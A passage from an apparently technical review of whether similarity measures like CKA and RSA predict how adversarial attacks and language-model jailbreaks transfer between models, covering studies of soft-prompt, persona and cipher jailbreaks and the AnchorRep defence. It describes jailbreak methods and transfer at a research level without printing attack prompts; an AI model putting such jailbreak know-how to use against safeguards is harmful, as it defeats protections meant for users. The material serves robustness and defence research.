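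Suppose the attacker instead adds a pattern δ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network moves the second network's output in the wrong direction for the attacker half the time, so it does no damage on average. The typical size of its effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, which is 1.2% with 4,096 units.

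Because these two networks differ only by a rotation, their CKA score and their RSA score with Euclidean distances are both 1. Yet one type of attack transfers completely between them, while attacks on activity barely transfer, because these attacks work only when the two networks' coordinates line up, which neither score measures.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in trained models. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks on the pixels transferred between the classifiers with little or no loss. Attacks on a hidden layer mostly failed to transfer, though a few on the first layer succeeded. For language models, they used soft prompts, which are strings of numbers that an attacker feeds in where the model normally receives its internal codes for words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model almost never worked on an independently developed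 one, but often worked on models fine-tuned from the same base model.

Models that take both images and text were a harder test, because earlier researchers had found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between them. Gupta and colleagues propose that an image acts like an attack on activity in these models, since each model has its own adapter that converts images into a form its language model can process. In support, they found that text jailbreaks transferred to many of the models, and that attacks on the converted image, at the point where it enters the language model, also transferred.

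Their similarity measurements show that a CKA score is weak evidence of whether two models share coordinates. They gave pairs of language models 100 text samples and calculated CKA and the average cosine between the two models' responses to the same text. Fine-tuned relatives scored above 0.99 on CKA and above 0.9 on cosine. Pairs of independent models all had cosines below 0.05, but their CKA scores ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. Soft prompts did not transfer between some pairs that were almost identical by CKA.

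Some of those high scores may be artefacts. With only 100 samples and 3,000 units, the formula from Murphy and colleagues gives unrelated noise a standard CKA score of about 0.97. Real responses vary in fewer directions than noise does, which reduces the bias, and the pairs that scored 0.4 show that bias alone can't explain the results. Gupta and colleagues describe the similarity measures as heuristic, and note that the success of their soft prompts varied a lot between runs and that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

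### What CKA misses and what it exaggerates

The worked cases involve single units, but CKA can also miss a change to most of a representation. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) took last-layer responses from the language model BERT and deleted their principal components (the independent directions in which the responses vary), starting with the weakest. They compared the reduced responses with the originals at each step and counted a change as detectable once the two were less similar than the responses of two BERT models trained from different random starts.

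CKA did not change detectably until 97% of the components had been deleted. By then, a linear classifier trained on the responses to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy, with chance at 50%. Procrustes distance changed detectably after about 85% of the components had been deleted, when accuracy was down to 70%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar test on an image classifier, in which CKA's threshold averaged 99% for the first and last layers.

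The cause is in the formula. If a system's independent directions have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the CKA score between the original responses and a version with some directions deleted is

√(sum of σ⁴ over the directions kept / sum of σ⁴ over all directions).

CKA weights each direction by the fourth power of its strength, so the strongest directions largely determine the score. Suppose one direction has strength 10 and 99 others have strength 1. Deleting all 99 weak directions leaves a CKA score of 0.995, although together they held almost half of the variance. Deleting only the strongest direction can lower the score sharply. In a synthetic test in *Geometric Stability* (2026), where the strengths fell off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, removing the first direction reduced CKA to 0.27.

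CKA gives more weight to the directions along which a network's representations vary most. This suits the purpose for which Kornblith and colleagues introduced it, but an attacker has no reason to prefer those directions. A direction along which representations of ordinary photographs barely vary can still have a large readout weight, and a small push along it may be enough to change the network's answer.

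Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores track behaviour on unusual inputs. They took 100 BERT models that differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning and tested them on sentence pairs for which a common shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The further a model's representations were from those of the most accurate model, the lower its accuracy tended to be. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy was 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes distance. The researchers computed the scores from ordinary sentences, yet the scores still gave some information about failures on the unusual ones.

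That is evidence for the statistical version, but the correlations were weaker in harder tests. When the models also differed in their original training, the correlations fell to about 0.23 on a test with antonyms and about 0.1 on a test with numbers. For 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, they were 0.04 for CKA and 0.06 for Procrustes distance. These correlations also concern differences in accuracy, not whether the models fail on the same inputs.

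The same limitation applies to a more favourable result. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that two systems become almost certain to have nearly equal accuracy as their representational similarity approaches 1, although systems with similar accuracy often have quite different representations. The first two worked cases fit this result, since both systems are perfectly accurate on the original stimuli, but the systems still have different weaknesses.

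CKA can also exaggerate differences. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens if some of the responses in a set all move the same distance in the same direction. As the distance grows, the CKA score between the original and altered sets approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/s × √D.

Here ρ is the share of responses in the smaller group, moved or unmoved, and m is that group's average response before the move. The average squared length of all the responses is s, and D is roughly the number of dimensions in which they vary. If a single response out of 10,000 moves, the first factor is about 0.0001, so one outlier can bring the score between two otherwise identical sets close to zero.

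Davari and colleagues confirmed this with a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved the last-layer responses to some of the images in a direction that crossed no class boundaries. CKA fell quickly to zero, although one linear classifier could sort both the original and the altered responses with more than 90% accuracy. Moving a single response had a similar effect, but it had to be moved much farther.

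They then trained a network to change the CKA scores between its layers while keeping its answers as close as possible to the original ones. They could raise or lower the scores at will, and even made the chart of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, while accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of the original 85.9%. In the one case where they looked inside the network, it had changed the scores by displacing some of the responses to a single class, much as the theory suggests. The scores compared layers of one network, so the results don't directly show that someone could disguise one model as another. But they are a good reason not to rely on CKA when a developer might benefit from a particular score.

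High scores can be misleading even without manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained normally with one that had memorised random labels and one that had never been trained. The early layers of the three networks had fairly high CKA scores with one another, but their filters looked completely different, and their features were not equally useful for classifying images. They acknowledge that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications, and they recommend using CKA alongside other measures rather than abandoning it.

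### Comparing sensitivity to small changes

Because adversarial changes are often small, it may be better to compare two systems' local geometry, which is how strongly each responds to small changes in a single stimulus. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz et al., 2024) measures local geometry with Fisher information, a standard quantity in statistics.

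Suppose that a system's response r to an image s is noisy, with probability p(r|s). The Fisher information at s is a table with one row and one column per pixel value:

I(s) = average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p(r|s) with respect to s.

The system's sensitivity to a small distortion ε, meaning a particular change to the pixels, is

d(ε) = √(εᵀ I(s) ε).

The sensitivity is high if an ideal observer could easily tell the distorted image from the original using only the noisy responses. Artificial networks usually have no noise, so Feather and colleagues assume a fixed amount of Gaussian noise in every unit. I(s) is then proportional to JᵀJ, where J lists how much each unit's response changes for a small change in each pixel. In the first worked case, A's sensitivity to x₃ is 0 and B's is 10, even at a stimulus where their responses are identical.

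An image has too many possible distortions to test them all, so Feather and colleagues search for the two that best separate a group of models. For each model, they calculate the logarithm of the ratio between its sensitivities to the two distortions. They then adjust both distortions to make this number vary as much as possible across the models, and call the resulting pair the principal distortions. Multiplying a model's sensitivity to every distortion by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, so the method compares patterns of weakness and ignores overall fragility.

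After trying the method on four simple models of early visual processing, they applied it to layers of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50. AlexNet was relatively more sensitive to distortions in textured or high-contrast parts of the image, and ResNet50 to distortions in smooth areas such as a plain background. This difference was consistent across 100 photographs and reappeared when both networks were retrained from different random starts. The distortions also affected the two networks' classifications differently.

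Next they added versions of both networks trained on images with altered textures, a method meant to make networks rely more on shape. The principal distortions still separated the models by architecture. When they added adversarially trained versions instead, the distortions separated the models by training. Most layers of the ordinary networks were more sensitive to what looked like unstructured noise, while most layers of the adversarially trained ones were more sensitive to smooth patches of colour and shading around edges. Adversarial training evidently had a larger effect on which small distortions mattered most than the choice between these two architectures did.

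Feather and colleagues chose the distortions to make the models look as different as possible, so their results show that the models differ, but not by how much for a typical distortion. They also did not test whether models with similar local geometry share adversarial examples.

The result also depends on where researchers measure the sensitivity. At the hidden layer, Fisher information shows the extra response to x₃ in the first worked case. But it is the same for the systems with different readouts, and it shows a spurious difference when a unit has been rescaled. Measured at the output, it gives the right result in all three cases, because it then includes the readout and is unaffected by any rearrangement inside the network. For a system with a single output, measuring there amounts to comparing gradients.

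In *Fisher-IRG*, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) provide evidence from language and vision models that the readout matters in practice. They weight each direction in a hidden layer by how much a small movement along it changes the probabilities of the model's possible answers. Movements of similar length had substantially different effects on those probabilities. They studied directions within single models and did not compare models, but their result points to the same weakness in RSA, which depends only on the length of a movement.

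Local measures strictly hold only for infinitely small changes, so they can also miss vulnerabilities to larger ones. Suppose system B in the first worked case ignored x₃ unless x₃ was below −0.1, and responded with a weight of 10 below that point. At any ordinary stimulus, its local geometry would be the same as A's, but lowering x₃ by 0.3 would flip its answer at x₂ = 1.

Two papers combine local geometry across many stimuli into a single score. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) averages how well each system can detect a chosen set of small changes. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compares sensitivities across an input manifold, a smooth surface that contains the stimuli. Both require choosing which changes to count. If the surface contains only natural images, changes along it turn one natural image into another,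 and a score restricted to those changes would miss x₃, as RSA does. To predict adversarial failures, the score would have to include directions in which natural images do not vary.

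## Image classifiers: does similarity predict transfer?

Hand-built examples show that networks with a high similarity score can have different weaknesses, but not how often this happens in the classifiers people use. To measure that, researchers can score many pairs of trained networks for similarity, build attacks on one network in each pair, and check whether the attacks work better on the other network in pairs with higher scores. Only a few teams have done this with image classifiers, and their results conflict.

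### Twenty networks and fourteen attacks

The most extensive test is *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, in which Gerrit Klause and Niklas Bunzel compared 20 convolutional networks from a public library. For each pair of networks, they calculated CKA scores between layers and combined them into one score. The combined scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

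The range is narrow partly because each score combines many layers. Scores for individual pairs of layers ran from 0.02 to 0.99, but comparing one network's first layer with another's last reveals little about how alike the networks are. Klause and Bunzel therefore devised a second score that uses only layers at similar relative depths. It ranged from 0.40 to 0.75 and showed the resemblance within families such as the ResNets more clearly, but it didn't predict transfer any better.

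They used nine attack methods, five of them in both targeted and untargeted versions, for a total of 14 settings. For each setting and each source network, they correlated the similarity scores with the attack's success on the other 19 networks. No attack showed a consistent correlation across source networks. There were signs of a correlation when the source was AlexNet, a VGG network or a DenseNet, but not when the source was a ResNet or a RegNet. The two most similar networks, SqueezeNet and MNASNet, had one of the lowest transfer rates for some attacks.

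Network size may explain why only some sources showed a correlation. CKA scores were lower between networks with very different numbers of layers, and attacks had higher reported success rates on larger targets. AlexNet is one of the smallest networks, so the targets least similar to it are mostly large, which would make less similar targets look easier to attack. For a medium-sized ResNet, very small and very large targets both have low scores, so the effect of size largely cancels out. Klause and Bunzel recorded the strength of each correlation but not its direction, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

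The success rates are puzzling. Attacks built directly on a network succeeded about 87% of the time, but transferred attacks did better in ten of the 14 settings. Targeted attacks, which are normally harder, transferred better than untargeted ones, averaging 75% versus 46% with projected gradient descent, a common method. Attacks that search for the smallest change that works transferred 92% to 93% of the time, although Szegedy and colleagues had found that minimal changes rarely transfer.

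All of this would make sense if the figures for transferred attacks were the share of images that the target still classified correctly. Klause and Bunzel call them success rates throughout, so this is only a guess. If the guess is right, their conclusion that large networks are the most vulnerable to transferred attacks would be backwards. Their conclusion about CKA would stand, because reversing the scale changes the direction of a correlation but not its strength.

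### An accurate prediction of little use

Klause and Bunzel also trained a decision tree to predict the success rate from the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. A decision tree predicts a number by sorting cases with a series of yes-or-no questions. They trained it on 80% of the data, tested it on the rest, and compared its predictions with a constant guess, the average success rate in the training data.

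| Attacks | Reduction in squared error compared with a constant guess | Predictions within 1 percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 99% | 96% |
| Black-box, untargeted | 95% | 74% |
| Carlini–Wagner, targeted | 98% | 91% |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | 94% | 71% |
| Fast gradient sign, targeted | 69% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign, untargeted | −126% | 3% |
| All attacks, targeted | −25% | 4% |
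| All attacks, untargeted | −2% | 8% |

Black-box attacks use only a network's outputs, not its weights. Carlini–Wagner attacks search for a very small change to the input that causes a misclassification. The fast gradient sign method changes the input in a single step, in the direction that increases the source network's error.

Klause and Bunzel highlight an accuracy of over 90%, but it applies only to attacks whose reported success hardly varied. Success rates for the black-box and Carlini–Wagner attacks averaged 92% to 94%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Always guessing the average would typically be wrong by only about 3 points, which is close enough for most practical purposes. The tree was still much more precise than this constant guess, which came within one point only about a fifth of the time in the targeted versions.

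This precision may come from the layer counts rather than the similarity score. With only 20 networks, the number of layers largely identifies each one, and a random split puts the same networks in both the training and the test data. The tree could therefore have learned which networks have unusual success rates without using similarity. The lowest rates did involve two particular networks, SqueezeNet and AlexNet. Comparing this tree with one trained on layer counts alone would show how much the similarity score adds.

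To check whether the low variation explained the tree's accuracy, Klause and Bunzel trained another tree on all the attacks with little variation. Only about a third of its predictions came within one point. But these attacks had different average success rates, and the inputs did not include which attack had produced each result, so high precision was hardly possible.

The untargeted fast gradient sign attack is a more informative test because its success varied the most between networks, with a standard deviation of 22 points. A good forecast would be most useful for this attack, but the tree's squared error was more than twice that of the constant guess.

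In a follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) describe these results more favourably, as having demonstrated that CKA is effective for estimating the success of black-box attacks. They propose that organisations use CKA to choose source models for security tests, since testing every possible source is infeasible. A developer testing a new model would use at least one source model very similar to it and at least one very different from it, and preferably five or more in total. The similar models should share many of the new model's weaknesses, and the different ones should expose others.

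Cox and Bunzel suggest thresholds of about 0.55 for similar models and 0.35 for different ones, to be adjusted for each application. These are two standard deviations above and below the average score in the earlier study. If the scores in that study follow a bell curve, only about four of the 190 pairs would score above 0.55 and about four below 0.35, so most of the 20 networks would not count as similar to any other.

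The paper contains no new experiment. Using varied source models is still sensible, since near-duplicates would repeat much the same test. But a developer could also get variety by choosing different architectures, and neither paper shows that choosing by CKA exposes more weaknesses.

### A moderate correlation

Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) got a more positive result with a different score in *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*. They took five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, kept their representations fixed, and trained new readouts for three other image datasets: objects on varied backgrounds, small greyscale pictures of clothing, and aerial photographs. They then attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method.

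To compare two networks, they used the UMAP algorithm to make a low-dimensional map of the source's responses, in which images with similar responses lie close together. They then placed the target's responses on the same map and measured the distance between the two sets of points, on a scale from 0 (complete overlap) to 1. For one pair of networks, the distance was 0.09 for the objects, 0.12 for the clothing and 0.22 for the aerial photographs.

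Pairs of networks with greater overlap tended to show more successful transfer, with a correlation of 0.56. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, overlap accounts for about 31% of the variation in transfer. Dale and colleagues conclude that the method may predict transfer without knowledge of the attack, but they tested only one kind of attack and only five networks, which make ten pairs.

The score also relies on a map made from one network's units, which treats the other network's units as if they matched, although unit 12 in one network has no particular connection to unit 12 in another. The steps that Dale and colleagues list do not include aligning the units, so reordering one network's units might change the score without changing any of that network's answers. The distance is also sensitive to outliers, because it depends on the point that lies farthest from the other set.

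The thesis *Investigate the effect of neural network representations* tested whether attacks on a layer's representation transfer better when that representation is highly correlated with those of other models. The results were only sometimes consistent with this hypothesis.

### Shared data as a common cause

In *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Vu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with varying amounts of overlap in their data and tasks, then measured how similar the models' representations became. More overlap generally went with more similar representations, though the trend was weaker for models that generate text than for models that classify images or text. The paper also found that attacks transfer more easily between more similar vision models. This result was not in the 2025 preprint, *Exploring Causes of Representational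 Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, which covered only the effects of data and task overlap.

This supports the statistical version of the argument, that pairs with higher similarity scores have more transfer, but it doesn't show that similarity causes the transfer. Training on the same images could make two networks more similar and also give them the same weaknesses. Similarity and transfer would then rise together even if neither affected the other.

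There is good reason to suspect that training data is such a common cause. Szegedy and colleagues' enlarged attacks transferred far better between networks trained on the same images than between networks trained on different images. In both the non-robust features account and Stevinson and colleagues' superposition account, shared weaknesses come partly from the data.

A made-up example shows how misleading the overall correlation could be. Suppose that, across 200 pairs of networks, attacks transfer 60% of the time if the two networks share training data and 20% of the time if they don't, whatever their similarity. Of the 100 pairs that share data, 80 have a high similarity score, compared with 20 of the 100 pairs that don't.

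| Pairs | Transfer with high similarity | Transfer with low similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | 60% | 60% |
| Separate data | 20% | 20% |
| All pairs | 52% | 28% |

Across all pairs, high similarity goes with 24 points more transfer, but it makes no difference among pairs whose training data overlap to the same extent. The second comparison is more revealing because it holds data overlap constant.

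The studies with pretrained networks come close to this, because all their networks were trained on ImageNet. Klause and Bunzel found no consistent relationship between similarity and transfer, while Dale and colleagues found a moderate one, which differences in training data can't explain. Neither result is decisive, because similarity scores also tend to vary less among networks trained on the same data, which weakens any correlation. In the extreme case of classifiers that differed only in their random seeds, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* found that pixel attacks transferred almost perfectly, so there was almost no variation in transfer for a similarity score to predict.

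Researchers can also change the similarity while keeping the data the same. When Wiedeman and Wang did this with their pairs of digit classifiers, transfer fell considerably, so shared data can't be the whole explanation. However, their penalty may have changed more than the similarity. A complementary experiment would be to train two networks on separate images while rewarding them for producing similar RDMs. If attacks then transferred as well as they do between networks trained on the same images, that would be strong evidence that similarity itself affects transfer.

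Networks can also have similar architectures or tasks, and both can affect transfer. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022), which measures the similarity of 69 architectures by how well attacks transfer between them, reports that changing the architecture made more difference than changing the starting weights or training settings. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* cites evidence that targeted attacks still work between models with no training data in common, as long as many of their classes are the same. It also warns that researchers usually test transfer between models trained on the same benchmark, which has probably made attacks look more transferable than they would be in practice.

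A similarity score could still be useful even if shared training data turned out to explain most of the correlation. Developers often don't disclose what they trained on, so a high score might be the best available sign that two models share data. But a developer who already knew how much the data overlapped would learn little more about transfer from the score, and making the models less similar would not make them safer unless it also removed the weaknesses they had learned from the data.

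### Do robust networks converge?

Adversarially trained networks should be a favourable case for predicting shared failures. In "If you've trained one you've trained them all" (2022), Jones and colleagues proposed that such networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture, starting weights or training settings. They found that robust convolutional networks trained on ImageNet had similar representations and relied on similar image features, while ordinary networks did not. If the proposal were true, a developer could learn a great deal about one robust network's failures by studying another.

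Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, point out that the evidence came from a single dataset, relied heavily on CKA and focused on representations more than answers. They repeated the comparison with networks trained on the full ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10. On each dataset, they compared networks with the same level of robustness, and these levels ranged from none to resistance against fairly large changes.

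They measured similarity with CKA, Procrustes distance, a nearest-neighbour score and a topological measure, which compares features such as clusters and loops in the responses. On the full ImageNet, similarity rose with robustness on all four measures, as Jones and colleagues would expect. On the other two datasets, only the nearest-neighbour score correlated significantly with robustness. Similarity was still high on the 100-class subset, but not on CIFAR-10. The convergence on ImageNet is therefore not an artefact of CKA, but it doesn't hold for every dataset.

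Klabunde and colleagues measured agreement, the share of ordinary images that two networks put in the same class. Average agreement fell as robustness rose, even on ImageNet, where the representations became more similar. It was also well below the maximum possible given the small differences in accuracy between networks.

Adversarially trained networks can agree less often and still share more failures, because they are usually less accurate on ordinary images. Suppose two networks make independent errors. If each is 80% accurate, both are right on 64% of images and both are wrong on 4%. If each is 60% accurate, both are right on 36% and both are wrong on 16%. The less accurate pair may agree less often, but it shares four times as many failures. Researchers would need to compare robust networks' errors with this kind of baseline to show whether the networks share more failures than their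 accuracy alone would produce.

### The inverted-image test

Photographs make it hard to tell which features a network uses, because features occur together. If dog ears always appear with dog fur, one network could rely on the ears and another on the fur, and both would respond to dogs similarly. Klabunde and colleagues tried to separate such features with inverted images, a technique that Jones and colleagues had also used.

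The procedure starts with a target image x, perhaps of a fish, and a seed image s from a different class. An algorithm repeatedly alters the seed to reduce

‖f(s) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where f gives the network's response in the last layer before the readout. The result is an image to which the network responds almost as it does to the fish, although it started as a picture of something else. Because the algorithm only has to match the network's response, it adds the features that the network uses and tends to leave out the rest. In one example with two robust networks, the altered image gained the fish's fins and texture but not the dark background behind it.

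The researchers then give the altered image to a second network. This network should respond as it would to the fish if it relies on the same features as the first, but not if it relies on the background. They test each pair in both directions, because each network produces its own altered images.

On these images, both the representations and the predictions became more similar as robustness rose, on CIFAR-10 as well as ImageNet. This may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that adversarial training gives different architectures highly similar invariances on CIFAR-10, meaning that they ignore many of the same changes to an image. An inverted image tests much the same property, since the first network largely ignores what remains of the seed. Comparing responses to ordinary photographs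 does not test it, so networks can come to ignore more of the same changes without getting consistently higher similarity scores on those photographs.

The test also resembles an adversarial attack. For an ordinary network, the inverted image looks almost exactly like the seed, but the network responds to it as if it were the target. When a second ordinary network gives the same wrong answer, a targeted attack has in effect transferred. For robust networks, the altered images contain visible parts of the target, so answering "fish" may not be much of a mistake. *Defense That Attacks* reports that attacks generated with adversarially trained networks are more transferable, but that result doesn't show how far two robust networks agree.

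### Similar representations, different readouts

The representations on ImageNet had become more similar but the answers had not, and Klabunde and colleagues tried to find out why. One possible explanation was that the representations differed on a minority of images, too few to lower the overall score much. They took the most robust ImageNet networks and calculated similarity separately for images on which two networks agreed and images on which they disagreed.

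CKA, Procrustes distance and the topological measure were all higher for the images on which the networks disagreed. The nearest-neighbour score was lower for those images, as expected, but typically by less than one neighbour out of ten. So the networks' representations were about as similar when their answers differed as when they matched. This is a serious problem for premise 3, unless "using features in the same way" also covers the readout.

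The remaining possible explanation was the readout. To test it, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the final layer of each robust network with a new one trained on ordinary ImageNet images, leaving the representation unchanged. The new readouts were less accurate and less robust than the originals. Networks with new readouts still agreed with each other more often than the original robust networks or ordinary networks did, even though less accurate classifiers normally agree less because there are many ways to be wrong. The exceptions were pairs that included a ResNet18, whose new readout performed poorly.

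Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original readouts had not finished converging. Earlier research found that a network's layers converge roughly in order, from first to last, so the readout may receive stable representations only near the end of training. A retrained readout receives a fixed representation from the start. Standard training of a linear readout then has no poor local optima, so different starting weights should lead to nearly the same answers.

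The new readouts also shared a training procedure, which used no adversarial images, and this may account for some of the agreement. The networks still agreed on more images after retraining, even though their representations, and therefore any RSA score based on them, had not changed.

The same thing could happen when companies build products on public image models. If they keep the representation and train only a new readout, comparing the public models can't show how often the finished products will give the same answer. Klabunde and colleagues recommend treating similarity scores as exploratory and checking any conclusion with further experiments.

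## Language models: does similarity predict transfer?

The studies of image classifiers disagreed about whether similarity predicts transfer. Two studies of jailbreaks in language models report stronger relationships, although in one of them the sign of the relationship depends on the pairs of models compared.

### Twenty models and 10,000 harmless prompts

Angell and colleagues' 20 open models come from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Every model received the same prompts, which applied each of the 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests. A prompt's strength against a model is the average grade of the model's ten responses to it.

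To measure transfer, they calculated how well a prompt's strength against the source predicts whether it works on the target. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a random prompt that worked on the target was stronger against the source than a random prompt that failed. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose two prompts worked on the target, with source strengths of 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.1. The working prompt was stronger in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Only the order of the prompts by source strength matters, so a fragile target and a resistant one can get the same score. The AUROC is therefore closer to a measure of shared failure than a success rate is.

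They measured similarity with a version of the mutual nearest-neighbour score, using 100 neighbours for each harmless instruction. They divided the number of neighbours two models shared by the number of distinct neighbours in the two models' lists combined. Two models that share 67 of 100 neighbours score about 0.5, and few pairs scored higher. Because the instructions were harmless, a high score can't simply mean that both models had learned to refuse the same requests.

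No highly similar pair had weak transfer. Transfer varied widely among dissimilar pairs, and some transferred as strongly as similar pairs. Among these models, therefore, only a high similarity score was informative about transfer. Similarity tracked transfer more closely among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 pairs. Three of the six are Llama models of the same size, so some of those pairs are between closely related models.

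Angell and colleagues measured similarity at a layer 80% of the way through each model. They chose this depth because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship would probably be somewhat weaker in a new set of models. They also plotted all the pairs together, so if the most similar pairs came mostly from the same family, shared training could explain both their similarity and their transfer.

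The published version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that jailbreaks using a persona transferred far more often than those written in cipher. It presents this as evidence that natural-language attacks exploit what models have in common, while cipher attacks depend on the quirks of one model. A simpler explanation is that some models can't read the cipher well enough to give a harmful answer.

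### Training one model to imitate another

To test for a causal link, Angell and colleagues made pairs of models more similar by training one model (the student) on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained the student on its own earlier refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The training data included none of the other model's responses to harmful requests.

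The experiment used three pairs of models, each with a student and a teacher from different families. Similarity rose in all three pairs after the student was trained on the teacher's answers. It rose most for a Qwen student with a Gemma teacher, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the share of neighbours they had in common rose from about 44 in 100 to about 59. After training, prompts that were strong against the student were also more likely to work on its teacher. New attacks built on the trained student also transferred better than attacks built on the student before training.

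But imitation also teaches the student the other model's style, its level of detail and perhaps which requests to answer. Because the student trains on complete answers, its readout changes along with its representations. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of similar representations from those of similar behaviour in general. Transfer also didn't rise in step with similarity, which jumped early in training and then levelled off. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

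The way transfer was counted allows another explanation for the rise in transfer. In the test with existing jailbreaks, the prompts and the target stayed the same during training, so apart from chance variation in responses, only the set of prompts that counted as strong against the student could change. If the extra practice at refusing made the student harder to jailbreak, only the most powerful prompts would still count as strong, and those would tend to work on any target. A good control would be to train the student on a third model's answers and check whether transfer to the original target rises as much.

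Angell and colleagues also tried this training on models from the same family, but it barely changed their similarity. The causal evidence therefore comes from three pairs, each trained once with one group of settings.

### A correlation that reverses between families

Wertheizer and colleagues measured similarity on harmful prompts instead, at the middle layer of each model. They used one automated method to build attacks on each model and recorded how often the attacks worked on the others. They then correlated similarity with transfer for 13 models: six from the Mistral family, five from the Llama family, and Yi and Qwen, which they treated as a third family.

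| Similarity score | Correlation within families | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | +0.91 | −0.34 |
| RSA | +0.74 | −0.69 |

Two other similarity measures showed the same reversal. Wertheizer and colleagues interpret the positive correlations as evidence that attacks transfer through shared representational geometry, but this doesn't explain the negative ones. Their published RSA scores and success rates for individual pairs suggest a different explanation. Here are the averages for each kind of pair, counting transfer in both directions.

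| Pair | Number of pairs | RSA score | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Mistral-family models | 15 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 48% |
| Two Llama-family models | 10 | 0.74 to 0.93 | 8% |
| Yi and Qwen | 1 | 0.79 | 17% |
| Llama family with Yi or Qwen | 10 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 8% |
| Mistral family with any other | 42 | 0.08 to 0.14 | 27% |

The first three rows show pairs within families. Most of the highest RSA scores are in the Mistral family, where transfer is also highest, so the correlation is positive. The last two rows show pairs between families, where the similar pairs have little transfer and the dissimilar ones have more, so the correlation is negative.

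Pooling all 78 pairs would hide both patterns. Average transfer is 25% among the 36 pairs with RSA scores above 0.7 and 27% among the 42 pairs with scores below 0.2. A researcher who saw only these two figures would conclude that similarity made no difference.

This seems to be mainly because some targets are much easier to jailbreak than others. For every source, 60% to 82% of attacks succeeded against NeuralChat, a member of the Mistral family, but no more than 1% succeeded against Llama-3. Any pair that includes a Mistral-family model therefore tends to have high average transfer, however similar the two models are.

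Comparing different sources against the same targets removes this effect. Attacks on the six Mistral-family models worked 48% of the time when the source was from the same family (RSA around 0.9) and 44% when it was from another family (RSA around 0.1). Half of that small gap comes from Starling and OpenChat, whose representations are almost identical. Attacks on the Llama family worked 8% of the time from sources in the same family and 9% from the Mistral family. So with this attack, a developer could have learned very little about the risk to a given target from its similarity to the source.

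Some successful attacks aren't shared failures. Attacks built on Llama-3 worked on Llama-3 only 1% of the time but on NeuralChat 73% of the time. NeuralChat may answer many harmful requests even without an attack. Testing each target on the same requests without the attacks would show how much of its failure rate is due to transfer.

### The models left out

The correlations cover 13 of the 20 models in the study. Wertheizer and colleagues excluded Gemma and DeepSeek because their representations didn't resemble those of the groups they might have belonged to. They also excluded Hermes-2, which is harder to defend. Its representations resemble those of the other Mistral models, but attacks built on those models rarely work on it, while attacks built on Hermes-2 work well on several of them. Wertheizer and colleagues left it out because this asymmetry added noise. With Hermes-2 included, the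 CKA correlation within families falls from 0.91 to 0.78. That is still high, but a model with similar representations and different failures counts against the hypothesis.

The boundaries between families also affect the result. Baichuan2 isn't descended from Llama, but Wertheizer and colleagues put it in the Llama family because its representations are similar. By the same reasoning, Yi and Qwen could be added, since their RSA scores with the Llama models are nearly as high as the Llama models' scores with one another. The ten pairs that combine them would then count as pairs within a family. The remaining pairs between families would all have RSA scores between 0.08 and 0.14, too narrow a range to support much of a correlation in either direction.

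Another weakness is that the CKA scores within the Mistral family all round to 1.00, so the ranking of those 15 pairs depends on the third decimal place or beyond. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on tracing where a model came from, warns of the same upward bias in CKA that Murphy and colleagues described.

### Pushing representations apart

If shared geometry lets attacks transfer, changing that geometry should stop them. Wertheizer and colleagues built a defence, AnchorRep, on this idea. It adds a small set of weights to a model and trains them to lower the CKA score between the model's representations of harmful prompts and those of a fixed second model, the anchor. The training set included 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks.

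Repulsion from the anchor is one of several training goals. Another moves the representations of harmful prompts in a direction associated with refusing. Two more keep the model's representations and answers on harmless prompts close to the originals. Some models are also trained directly on refusals.

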